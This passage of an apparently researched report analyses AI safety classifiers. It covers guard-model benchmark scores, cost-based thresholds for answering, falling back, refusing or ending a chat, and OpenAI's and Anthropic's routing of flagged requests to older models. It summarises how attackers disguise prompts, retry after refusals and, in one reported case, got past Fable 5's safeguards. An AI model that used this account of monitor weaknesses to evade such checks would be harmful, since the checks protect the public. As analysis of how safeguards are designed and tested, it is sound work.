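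In the margin experiment, the whole cascade scored an F1 between 0.35 and 0.65, but elsewhere in the same paper LightGBM alone scored 0.948 on disguised prompts. This conflict would make sense if the classifier was trained on disguised text for the higher score and on plain text for the lower ones, but the paper doesn't explain it. The table is best read as an example of how a cascade may behave when attackers use a disguise its designers didn't anticipate.

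On familiar attacks, widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 changed F1 by about 0.001 and added less than a millisecond per request. On the five unfamiliar collections, the same change raised F1 from 0.478 to 0.573. An operator who tested only on familiar attacks would therefore see no reason to widen the margin.

A small model trained to decide which prompts to escalate had a similar weakness. It did better than a fixed margin on undisguised attacks while escalating fewer than 2% of prompts, but it did worse on disguised ones because its training data had led it to accept the first stage's confident answers.

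Placing the keyword filter in front of LightGBM lowered F1 on familiar attacks from 0.968 to 0.909. The filter decided 18% of prompts by itself, and no later stage could correct its mistakes.

### Small and large guard models

Many operators' first stage is a guard model, a language model trained to label requests or replies as safe or unsafe. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on requests, on the written reasoning of the models that answered them, and on the final answers. Five of the guard families came in more than one size. The table gives F1 scores as percentages, with the smallest version first and the largest second.

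| Family | Parameters | Requests | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 and 8 billion | 48.4, 73.1 | 52.9, 63.1 | 51.0, 66.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 and 9 billion | 49.4, 60.5 | 53.9, 59.0 | 50.4, 57.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 and 8 billion | 85.5, 88.4 | 71.8, 75.7 | 81.5, 83.6 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5 and 8 billion | 83.5, 91.2 | 65.9, 82.6 | 68.7, 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 and 8 billion | 88.2, 88.3 | 76.6, 84.3 | 81.7, 86.1 |

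Model family mattered more than size. The smallest Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard models all did much better on requests than the larger Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models. Within the three better families, size made a modest difference on requests, and almost none for YuFeng-XGuard. Size usually made more difference on reasoning and final answers, so an operator might use a small guard for incoming requests and a larger one for what the model writes. But F1 combines misses and false alarms, so these scores don't show which small guard would miss the least at a threshold low enough for a first stage.

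Other work also finds that larger guards perform only slightly better. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard with 0.3 billion parameters that came within 1.7 F1 points of the best 7-billion-parameter guard on requests. *UniGuard* (2026) reports only marginal improvements from enlarging its guard from 0.6 to 4 or 8 billion parameters. Both papers evaluated their own models.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the smaller versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma did better than the larger ones, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found for the same two families. Which size does better can evidently depend on the test. All ten guards in that study also did worse on 145 new prompts than on 1,300 from public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy but also the largest drop, 57.2%, compared with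 6.3% for the guard that dropped least. A high score on public benchmarks may therefore reflect familiarity with them, which is a poor basis for choosing a first stage.

A guard can also fail because its designers built it to detect a different danger. Majhi and colleagues got an F1 of zero from the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on their jailbreak prompts. They explain that it checks for harmful subject matter, while many jailbreaks only tell a model to ignore its instructions or play a role. Lowering the threshold is unlikely to fix this mismatch.

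### Guards in other languages

Small guards can do better in another language than in English. The smallest Qwen3Guard in the test by Wu and colleagues scored 89.7 on Chinese requests and 84.2 on English ones, and the largest version improved both scores by about the same amount. The gap between small and large models was larger in *CHILLGuard* (2026), which introduces guards built for Chinese. On one group of harm categories, its 1.7-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of about 84, compared with about 91 for the 8-billion-parameter one. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that size matters most for requests that mix or switch languages and for attempts to manipulate the guard. Its developers also made their 14-billion-parameter guard much smaller through compression and kept over 98% of its benchmark accuracy, which is another way to get a first stage that is inexpensive to run.

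Rarer languages may be harder than Chinese, which is well represented in training data. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards, models that decide whether an AI agent may take its next step, such as sending a payment. They translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and left everything else unchanged, including the step to be judged, so any consistent change in a guard's decisions came from the language of the request.

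Every statistically significant loss of recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nemotron Nano 9B lost 3.1 percentage points in German, 4.5 in French and 7.4 in Amharic. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters kept their recall, but several blocked up to 5 percentage points more of the harmless steps. The largest commercial models hardly changed. One guard with 7.6 billion parameters also blocked more harmless steps in several languages, so size wasn't the only factor.

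In a first stage, lost recall matters more than extra false alarms, because a second stage can clear the false alarms. If a small guard's recall falls from 96% to 88.6%, as Nemotron Nano's did in Amharic, it misses about 11 of every 100 harmful requests instead of 4. These guards judged an agent's actions, and most of the surrounding text stayed in English, so conversations entirely in a rarer language could produce larger losses.

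### When a weak first stage is good enough

If an operator needs the whole system to catch 80% of harmful requests, and the second stage catches 84% of those it receives, the first stage must catch at least 0.80/0.84 = 95.2%. It must do so at the threshold the operator will use, on harmful requests rather than merely on-topic ones, and on each kind of traffic separately. The Gemini probe would meet this requirement on long prompts but not on stories, at least at the single reported threshold.

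If the first stage misses too many attacks, the next step is to look at the scores of the missed ones. When most are just below the threshold, lowering it will catch them, as long as the operator can handle the extra escalations. When most have very low scores, as with GuardChain's unfamiliar attacks, the operator would have to escalate nearly every request to catch them. More varied training data or a different kind of classifier would then help more than a lower threshold.

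Some weak spots are easy to recognise in advance, such as a language or prompt length on which the first stage did badly. The operator can send all such requests straight to the second stage. If they make up 3% of traffic, the escalation rate rises by at most 3 percentage points, and the first stage can't miss any harmful requests among them. Majhi and colleagues suggest a similar rule that widens the margin when a prompt contains many unfamiliar word fragments.

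The recall a first stage needs depends on how much harm a miss can do. For insults or spam, where each miss does limited damage, a first stage that catches 90% may be a reasonable way to save money. For help with weapons, a single success could be very serious, and an attacker can try again after a refusal. In the million-request example, the cascade misses about 19% of harmful requests. If each attempt had an independent 19% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. For these subjects, the first stage needs high recall on a fixed set of requests and must also withstand people who keep changing their requests to get past it.

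## Choosing whether to answer, hand over, refuse or end the exchange

A classifier's score estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, but the operator still has to decide what the system does at each score. The best action also depends on the subject, because some wrong answers do far more damage than others, and on whether another model could handle the request better.

The table gives an invented policy for a general chatbot, although several cells follow what Anthropic and OpenAI do. The columns show how likely the request is to be harmful, except in the last row, where they show how likely the user is to be in danger.

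| Subject | Very low | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology | Answer | Hand to a less capable model | Refuse | End the exchange |
| Offensive cybersecurity | Answer | Hand to a less capable model | Refuse | Refuse, and suspend access if it continues |
| Extracting the model's hidden reasoning | Answer | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Abuse aimed at the model | Answer | Answer | Refuse and redirect | End the exchange after repeated refusals |
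| Emotional distress | Answer | Hand to a better-suited model | Hand to a better-suited model | Hand over and give crisis contacts, but never end the exchange |

"Low" and "high" have no fixed values here. A 1% chance of harm may be negligible for spam and far too high for virology.

### Setting thresholds by the cost of errors

An operator can work out the cut-offs by giving each mistake a penalty. The penalties below are invented, and *p* is the probability that a request is harmful.

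| Action | Cost if harmless | Cost if harmful | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 1,000 | 1000*p* |
| Fallback | 2 | 100 | 2(1 − *p*) + 100*p* |
| Refuse | 10 | 20 | 10(1 − *p*) + 20*p* |
| End the exchange | 30 | 0 | 30(1 − *p*) |

A fallback carries a small penalty when the user is harmless, because the answer may be worse. Refusing a harmful request still carries a penalty of 20, because the attacker can reword it and try again.

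The system should take whichever action has the lowest expected loss. Answering and falling back have equal expected losses when 1000*p* = 2(1 − *p*) + 100*p*, which gives 902*p* = 2, or *p* ≈ 0.002. The same method gives thresholds of *p* ≈ 0.09, above which refusing has a lower expected loss than falling back, and *p* = 0.5, above which ending the exchange has a lower expected loss than refusing.

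| Probability of harm | Answer | Fallback | Refuse | End | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 10.0 | 30.0 | Answer |
| 1% | 10.0 | 3.0 | 10.1 | 29.7 | Fallback |
| 20% | 200.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 24.0 | Refuse |
| 80% | 800.0 | 80.4 | 18.0 | 6.0 | End |

If a stricter action adds a loss of *a* on harmless requests and avoids a loss of *b* on harmful ones, the system should switch to it when the probability that the request is harmful, *p*, reaches *a*/(*a* + *b*). Moving from an answer to a fallback adds a loss of 2 on harmless requests and avoids a loss of 900 on harmful ones, so the threshold is 2/902. The system therefore hands over a request that is 99.7% likely to be harmless, because a needless fallback is much less harmful than a wrong answer to a harmful request.

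Without a fallback, the system would switch from answering to refusing when the probability that a request is harmful reaches about 1%. Adding a fallback gives attackers less help on requests between 0.2% and 1%, but more on those between 1% and 9%, which the system would otherwise have refused. At 5%, the fallback raises the expected loss from harmful requests from 1 to 5 but lowers the expected loss to harmless users from 9.5 to 1.9, so it is still better overall.

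The thresholds also depend on how bad the harm is. If harmful answers from both models are ten times as bad, the fallback starts at 0.02% and refusal at 0.8%. The threshold for ending the exchange stays at 50%, because neither refusing nor ending gives the attacker an answer.

Nobody can measure precisely how much harm each kind of mistake does, but an operator can check whether a threshold is reasonable by working out what it implies about those harms. Refusing every request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, and answering the rest, implies that refusing a harmful request does 99 times as much good as refusing a harmless one does damage. That ratio may be too low for malware and is probably too high for mild insults.

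### When the scores are badly calibrated

These thresholds apply to true probabilities. A classifier's raw scores can be very different, especially if harmful requests were much more common in its training data than in real traffic.

Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and is well calibrated on that mixture, but only 1 in 1,000 real requests is harmful. A score of 0.6 means the odds that a request is harmful are 1.5 to 1 in the training data, but 1.5 to 999 in real traffic, or a probability of 0.15%. The best action is to answer, with an expected loss of 1.5. An operator who applied the 0.5 threshold to the raw score would end the exchange, with an expected loss of about 30.

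| Change of action | True probability | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to fallback | 0.0022 | 0.69 |
| Fallback to refusal | 0.091 | 0.990 |
| Refusal to ending | 0.5 | 0.999 |

The correction assumes that only the proportion of harmful requests has changed, and that the requests themselves look like those in training. It also leaves the upper thresholds very close together, so a tiny error in the raw score can make the system end the exchange instead of using a fallback.

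Scores that are too low cause the opposite problem. If requests scored at 0.1% are actually harmful 1% of the time, the system answers them with an expected loss of 10 when a fallback would have an expected loss of 3. Checking for this takes a lot of labelled data. If 10,000 requests each have a 0.2% chance of being harmful, only about 20 will be harmful, and the count could easily be 15 or 25 by chance. For requests with such low scores, an operator should treat the threshold as approximate.

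### Refusing a request

A model can refuse in its own words, which makes the refusal look like any other reply. It can also answer the safe part of a request and leave out the rest, which OpenAI calls a safe completion. OpenAI reports that training GPT-5 to do this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with refusal-based training. In the worked example, a good safe completion would serve harmless users better than a refusal, so the system could use it at a lower probability of harm than would justify refusing.

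Anthropic's API lets other companies' software use its models. When a classifier refuses a request, the API returns a normal response with "refusal" as its stop reason. The response usually names a category, such as cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns developers that they won't see these refusals if they only monitor error rates. A refused request in a batch job also counts as a success. The API returns an error only for other problems, such as input that fails validation or copyright checks.

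A refusal can also affect later turns, because the request that triggered it stays in the history. The classifier keeps refusing until the developer removes or rewords that request, or clears the conversation.

Anthropic charges for some refusals in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. As of September 2026, it bills for refusals that arrive before any output in three categories where it measures few false positives: biology, help with developing competing AI models, and extraction of the model's reasoning. It doesn't bill for such refusals in cybersecurity or general harms.

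In terms of the worked example, the charge makes refusal a better response to a harmful request, because each further attempt costs the attacker money, but a worse response to a harmless one, because the user pays and gets nothing. The charge is therefore reasonable only where false alarms are rare.

### Stopping an answer midway

A classifier that checks a reply as the model writes it may stop the reply after the user has seen part of it. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, and bills them for the input and the text already sent. Discarding the text doesn't help if the user has read it, so the harm prevented depends on how early the classifier stops the reply.

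If a user may be breaking OpenAI's rules, the company can instead hold back the whole reply until it passes further checks. In the worked example, suppose this delay counts as a loss of 0.5 for a harmless user and prevents 900 of the 1,000 in harm. Ignoring the check's false alarms, the delay is then worth using once the probability of harm reaches about 0.06%, well below the threshold for a fallback.

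ChatGPT users may see a notice that an extra check is running. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that the notice alone doesn't mean OpenAI has found a violation. If OpenAI withholds the answer, it suggests narrowing the request, for example by leaving out exploit details that a defensive task doesn't need. Around the launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI also let users choose between waiting and retrying with a faster model that might be less capable.

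### Errors and suspended access

An operator can also act against the account. If an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and emails the organisation a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

This could punish a whole company for what one customer does. OpenAI therefore recommends that companies attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, to every request. After a high-confidence violation, it can block that identifier from its models without blocking the company's other users. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier, so a false alarm at this stage has serious consequences for the person affected.

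The rules for cybersecurity are milder. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company revokes access temporarily, and a user who thinks this was a mistake can appeal before the seven-day period ends. It suspends an individual user only after human review and warnings. For organisations whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, it also blocks individual requests, sometimes in the middle of a reply. OpenAI acknowledges that these systems are "still being calibrated" and may flag legitimate security research.

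Suspending a user requires more evidence than refusing a request, and an operator can get it by combining flags from several requests. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is malicious, and a malicious user is ten times as likely as a legitimate one to trigger a flag on any given request. If the flags are independent, one flag raises the probability that the user is malicious to about 1%, two to 9%, three to 50% and four to 91%.

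However, flags on the same person are rarely independent. A security researcher who studies malware may trigger one every hour for the same innocent reason, so the tenth flag adds almost no evidence beyond the first. An operator who relied only on the number of flags would suspend the most active legitimate researchers, which is a good reason to have a person review an account before suspending it.

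### Ending a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its consumer chat apps. The model itself decides when to do this, rather than a classifier threshold triggering it (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). Claude should end a conversation only when the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect a persistently harmful or abusive user have failed.

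Anthropic let Claude end conversations mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed what Anthropic calls apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and it tended to end such conversations when it could. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether models have any moral status, but regards the feature as an easy precaution in case they do. It called the feature an ongoing experiment and expected the vast majority of users never to notice it. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a journalist tried to trigger the feature, but Claude kept chatting.

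The feature does little to stop a determined attacker. The user can't send new messages in the ended conversation, but can start another immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The worked example is therefore optimistic in assigning a penalty of zero to ending a harmful exchange. If the penalty were 15 because the attacker can start again, the threshold for ending would rise from 50% to 80%. If it were 20, the same as for a refusal, ending would never be better than refusing.

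Anthropic also directs Claude not to end a conversation when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. A single probability of harm can't capture this exception, because someone who asks about lethal doses may be a danger to others or may be suicidal. Cutting off a suicidal person could be far worse than the loss of 30 assumed for a harmless user. A system that can end conversations therefore needs a separate score for danger to the user, and a high score should prevent it from ending the conversation.

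### Handing distressed users to another model

OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that it would soon hand some conversations over to a reasoning model when it detected signs of acute emotional distress, whichever model the user had chosen. It argued that its reasoning models spend longer considering the context, follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

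The test that began later that month covered more than acute distress. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The system chose a model for each message, and any switch was temporary.

Many of the objections came from users of GPT-4o, an older model that some valued for its warmth. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT didn't tell users when it switched models. One user's tests suggested that it often rerouted harmless emotional or personal messages and questions about the model's own persona. Critics found this patronising and wanted to know what triggered a switch. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reported that others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children.

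Turley replied that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, and that OpenAI wanted to learn from real use before a wider rollout. This answered only part of the complaint, since users won't ask about a switch unless they suspect one. By contrast, users see a notice when Claude Opus 5 hands a request to another model. Anthropic also lets them turn off automatic switching, so the conversation pauses instead.

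In October, CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions* reported that OpenAI would now send sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead. OpenAI had just updated this faster model to recognise distress better.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published its results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025. Automated tests compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant on difficult conversations, and clinicians compared the new model's replies with GPT-4o's.

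| Subject | Desired responses, August version | Desired responses, October version | Reduction in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI estimated that undesired responses in real traffic fell by 65% to 80% compared with the August version. The clinicians' ratings are the most relevant to users who had chosen GPT-4o, because they compare that model with the one the router could give those users. The ratings are somewhat uncertain, since clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of them.

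The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the tests were built around cases that the company's existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score low. Even so, a score of 27% raises doubts about any messages that the September router sent to that version. The tests compared two versions of GPT-5, so they don't show whether the August one was better than GPT-4o.

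All these figures measure the models' replies. They don't include the router's recall or false positive rate.

OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 50 in every 100,000. A hypothetical router with 96% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch 48 of these, but it would also needlessly switch about 1,000 other messages, or about 21 for each one it caught. The complaints about harmless messages being switched are therefore to be expected even if the router is fairly accurate.

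Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a needless switch does. If missing a message from someone at risk does 100 units of harm and a needless switch does 1, the router prevents 4,800 units of harm and causes 1,000. If users dislike the switch so much that it does 5 units of harm, the router causes 5,000 and does more harm than good. A clear notice might reduce that harm, and so might a second check on flagged messages, by removing some of the needless switches.

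### Where the practice stands

OpenAI removed the router for many users within three months. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported on a release note of 11 December 2025 announcing the end of automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan. The Decoder pointed out that this also ended the hand-over of distressed users on those plans. OpenAI justified the change by saying that the new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, now scored better on safety tests. It kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers.

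Cost may also have played a part. The router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and these models need more computation per answer. But OpenAI's safety argument is sound if the scores reflect real conversations. A hand-over disrupts the user, so it is worthwhile only while the second model handles the message better than the default would.

OpenAI also announced that it would remove GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the complaints, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, according to The Daily Dot's *ChatGPT is retiring some of its models ahead of Valentine’s Day*. In May, OpenAI began retiring o3 and GPT-4.5 as well, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Removing old models reduces the number of users who can end up with one that handles distress badly.

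OpenAI has since concentrated on improving the default model. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They address a weakness of judging messages one at a time, since a question that looks ordinary may mean something else given what the user said in an earlier conversation.

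In tests that spread warning signs across several conversations, OpenAI reported that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so these figures don't show how often the model still fails. OpenAI's post doesn't mention handing conversations to another model, so it is unclear whether the router still moves distressed messages for Plus and Pro subscribers.

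## Sending flagged requests to a less capable model

OpenAI sent distressed users' messages to a model that it expected to handle them better. In cybersecurity and biology, developers have instead used fallbacks to keep requests away from the model best able to help with them.

The reasoning is that a new model adds danger only through what it can do that older models, search engines and textbooks can't. If an older model answers a flagged request, the user gets nothing that wasn't already available. A harmless user whose request is flagged by mistake then gets a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal.

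Because false alarms do less harm when flagged requests go to a fallback model, the developer can also flag far more requests. Suppose 5 of 1,000 biology requests are dangerous. A narrow classifier flags 50 requests and catches 4 of the 5, while a broad one flags 900 and catches all 5. If the system refused every flagged request, the broad classifier would block 895 harmless ones. With a fallback, an older model answers those requests, which makes the broad classifier practical.

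This argument assumes that the older model adds little risk in the subject concerned and has adequate safeguards of its own, since dangerous requests now reach it. It also assumes that the classifier catches these requests, because any it misses still go to the most capable model.

If the older model is far weaker, an attacker gets much less help from it, but so does a researcher whose harmless request sets off a false alarm. If the two models are nearly equal, a false alarm does little harm, but the fallback gives hardly any protection. Fallback therefore works best where dangerous requests need abilities that most harmless ones don't.

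### OpenAI's fallback from GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that OpenAI described its safeguards as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyber-attacks. OpenAI also delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale.

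OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how classifiers looked for signs of suspicious cyber activity and rerouted high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI considered less capable at cyber tasks. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, but warned that the classifiers could flag legitimate security work and even activity unrelated to cybersecurity.

Some of the early checks applied to whole accounts. A developer whose account OpenAI had flagged could get GPT-5.3-Codex back by joining a verified-access programme. A false alarm in an account-level check is much more harmful than is assumed in the argument for fallback, because the developer's ordinary programming may also go to the older model. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

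Users didn't always see the switch, either. At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a message when it happened, though OpenAI promised to add one to its other software within days. API customers could find the name of the responding model in their logs. Other users might have noticed worse answers without knowing why.

The verified-access programme addresses a problem that better classifiers can't fully solve. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from someone planning a break-in. OpenAI acknowledged that such restrictions had hindered good-faith work. Individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only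 programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in API credits for defensive work. It still prohibited verified users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or testing other people's systems without authorisation.

OpenAI had rated no earlier model High, and the case for GPT-5.2 as a safe substitute rests mainly on that classification. *Cyber Safety* does not measure how much less an attacker could get from GPT-5.2, which was only one version older.

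The June 2026 version of *Cyber Safety* still describes this rerouting only for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's system cards for later models, from GPT-5.4 in March to GPT-6 Astra in September, describe monitors that block dangerous answers. This suggests that OpenAI has largely replaced rerouting with blocking in cybersecurity. Verified access remains, since some of the blocks introduced with GPT-5.5 apply only to users OpenAI hasn't vetted.

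### Anthropic's fallbacks from Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has used fallback more widely and kept it for longer. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so the Mythos 5 test results show what Fable 5 could do without its classifiers. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user saw a notice.

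Anthropic reported at launch that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct flags, so it isn't a false positive rate, and it counts a session with one flagged request the same as a session with twenty. The average also doesn't show how much the burden differs between users. If biologists and security researchers accounted for 4% of sessions, and all of those sessions but no others fell back to the less capable model, the overall rate would still be under 5%.

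Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and its companion page for the Opus models list the subjects that trigger a switch. The table shows these subjects as of October 2026 and the model that takes over.

| Subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
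| Some work on developing frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | An Opus model | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

The last row concerns distillation, which means using a model's output to train a competing model. The argument for fallback is weaker here, because answers from an Opus model are also worth copying. That may be why the Opus models block these requests instead of passing them to an even less capable model.

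Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or hiding from security software, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual-use work includes penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and writing exploits, code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop both classes. Low-risk dual-use work includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests but stop a large fraction. Debugging, installing patches and other routine work count as benign.

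Anthropic deliberately stops some harmless and low-risk requests, which it calls a "safety margin". A classifier that flags these too is less likely to miss a dangerous request that looks slightly safer than it is. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which it could justify partly because users whose requests were flagged would still get an answer.

### How much less the older model can do

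According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable 5 passes to it. Anthropic's findings support a more limited claim, with stronger evidence in biology than in cybersecurity.

In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. Mythos-class models also beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapists need this skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. These results show a large gap in research ability, which is reasonable but indirect evidence of how much each model would help someone make a weapon.

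By August, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8 and better at biology. The change gave harmless users better answers, but probably gave attackers somewhat more help too.

The evidence on cybersecurity came from a dispute with the US government. Researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write a demonstration exploit for one of them. After learning of this, the government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

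Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Fable 5. It had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, but the finding is specific enough for others to check.

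The same finding weakens the case for fallback on this kind of request. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the switch withholds almost nothing from an attacker. The fallback would still make a difference for vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic also admitted that the new classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging. The best argument for the classifier is that it provides a safety margin, since someone who can get borderline requests past a classifier may go on to try worse ones.

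A model's place in a company's range is also a poor guide to its ability. *Claude Fable 5.2*, an Anthropic product page from November 2026, compares three of the company's models without the safeguards that apply to the general public's use.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber scenarios | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Rediscovering known vulnerabilities | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
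| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Opus 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 on all three tests, although Mythos is supposed to be the more capable line. A fallback from Fable 5.1 to "the latest Opus" would have sent dangerous requests to a model at least as able to help with them. Anthropic avoided this by naming specific older models and by giving Opus 5.5 its own fallbacks. But the table leaves out the fallback models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so it doesn't show how much less capable they are.

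Keeping the same fallback model protects against this mistake but makes false alarms more harmful over time. Opus 4.8 was the cyber fallback for Fable 5 in June and still was for Fable 5.2 in November. As Fable improved over that period, a security researcher lost more capability each time a classifier wrongly flagged a request.

### Safeguards on the older model

One of Anthropic's outside testers found that Fable 5 resisted harmful cyber requests better than any other model it tried, including Opus 4.7 and 4.8. If Opus 4.8 complies with harmful requests more often than Fable 5, falling back to it lowers risk only if Anthropic is right about how much less capable it is.

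The biology safeguards depend even more on that judgement. Those on earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. In June, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and models had become better at real scientific work. Yet the biology safeguards on Opus 5 resemble those on Opus 4.8. Concern about well-resourced attackers applies to any capable model, so Anthropic can justify the Opus 5 safeguards only by the model's more limited ability to carry out long research projects.

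### Fewer false alarms and an unknown number of misses

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a broad classifier that sent almost all biology requests to a less capable model. It argued that a precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer, and that the broad one let everyone else use Fable 5 in the meantime.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower version of the classifier on 7 August. The company had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", its written rules about what to allow, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, explain symptoms, teach biology and help healthcare professionals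 with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes the change as a loosening, while Anthropic emphasises that the classifier became better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a better classifier can flag fewer requests without missing more dangerous ones. Flagging fewer with the same classifier would normally let more dangerous requests through.

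We can't separate these two effects using the 85% figure. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 biology fallbacks, of which 100 were requests from people seeking to do harm, and the new one causes 1,500. If all 8,500 requests that no longer fall back are harmless, the new classifier still catches all 100 harmful requests. If 20 of them are harmful, it catches only 80. Fallbacks drop by 85% in both cases.

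Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it did not report the classifier's recall or compare it with the old classifier. Most of the requests that Fable 5 now answers are probably far from anything dangerous, so the loss of recall may be small. But Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and they could use the newly allowed subjects to do this.

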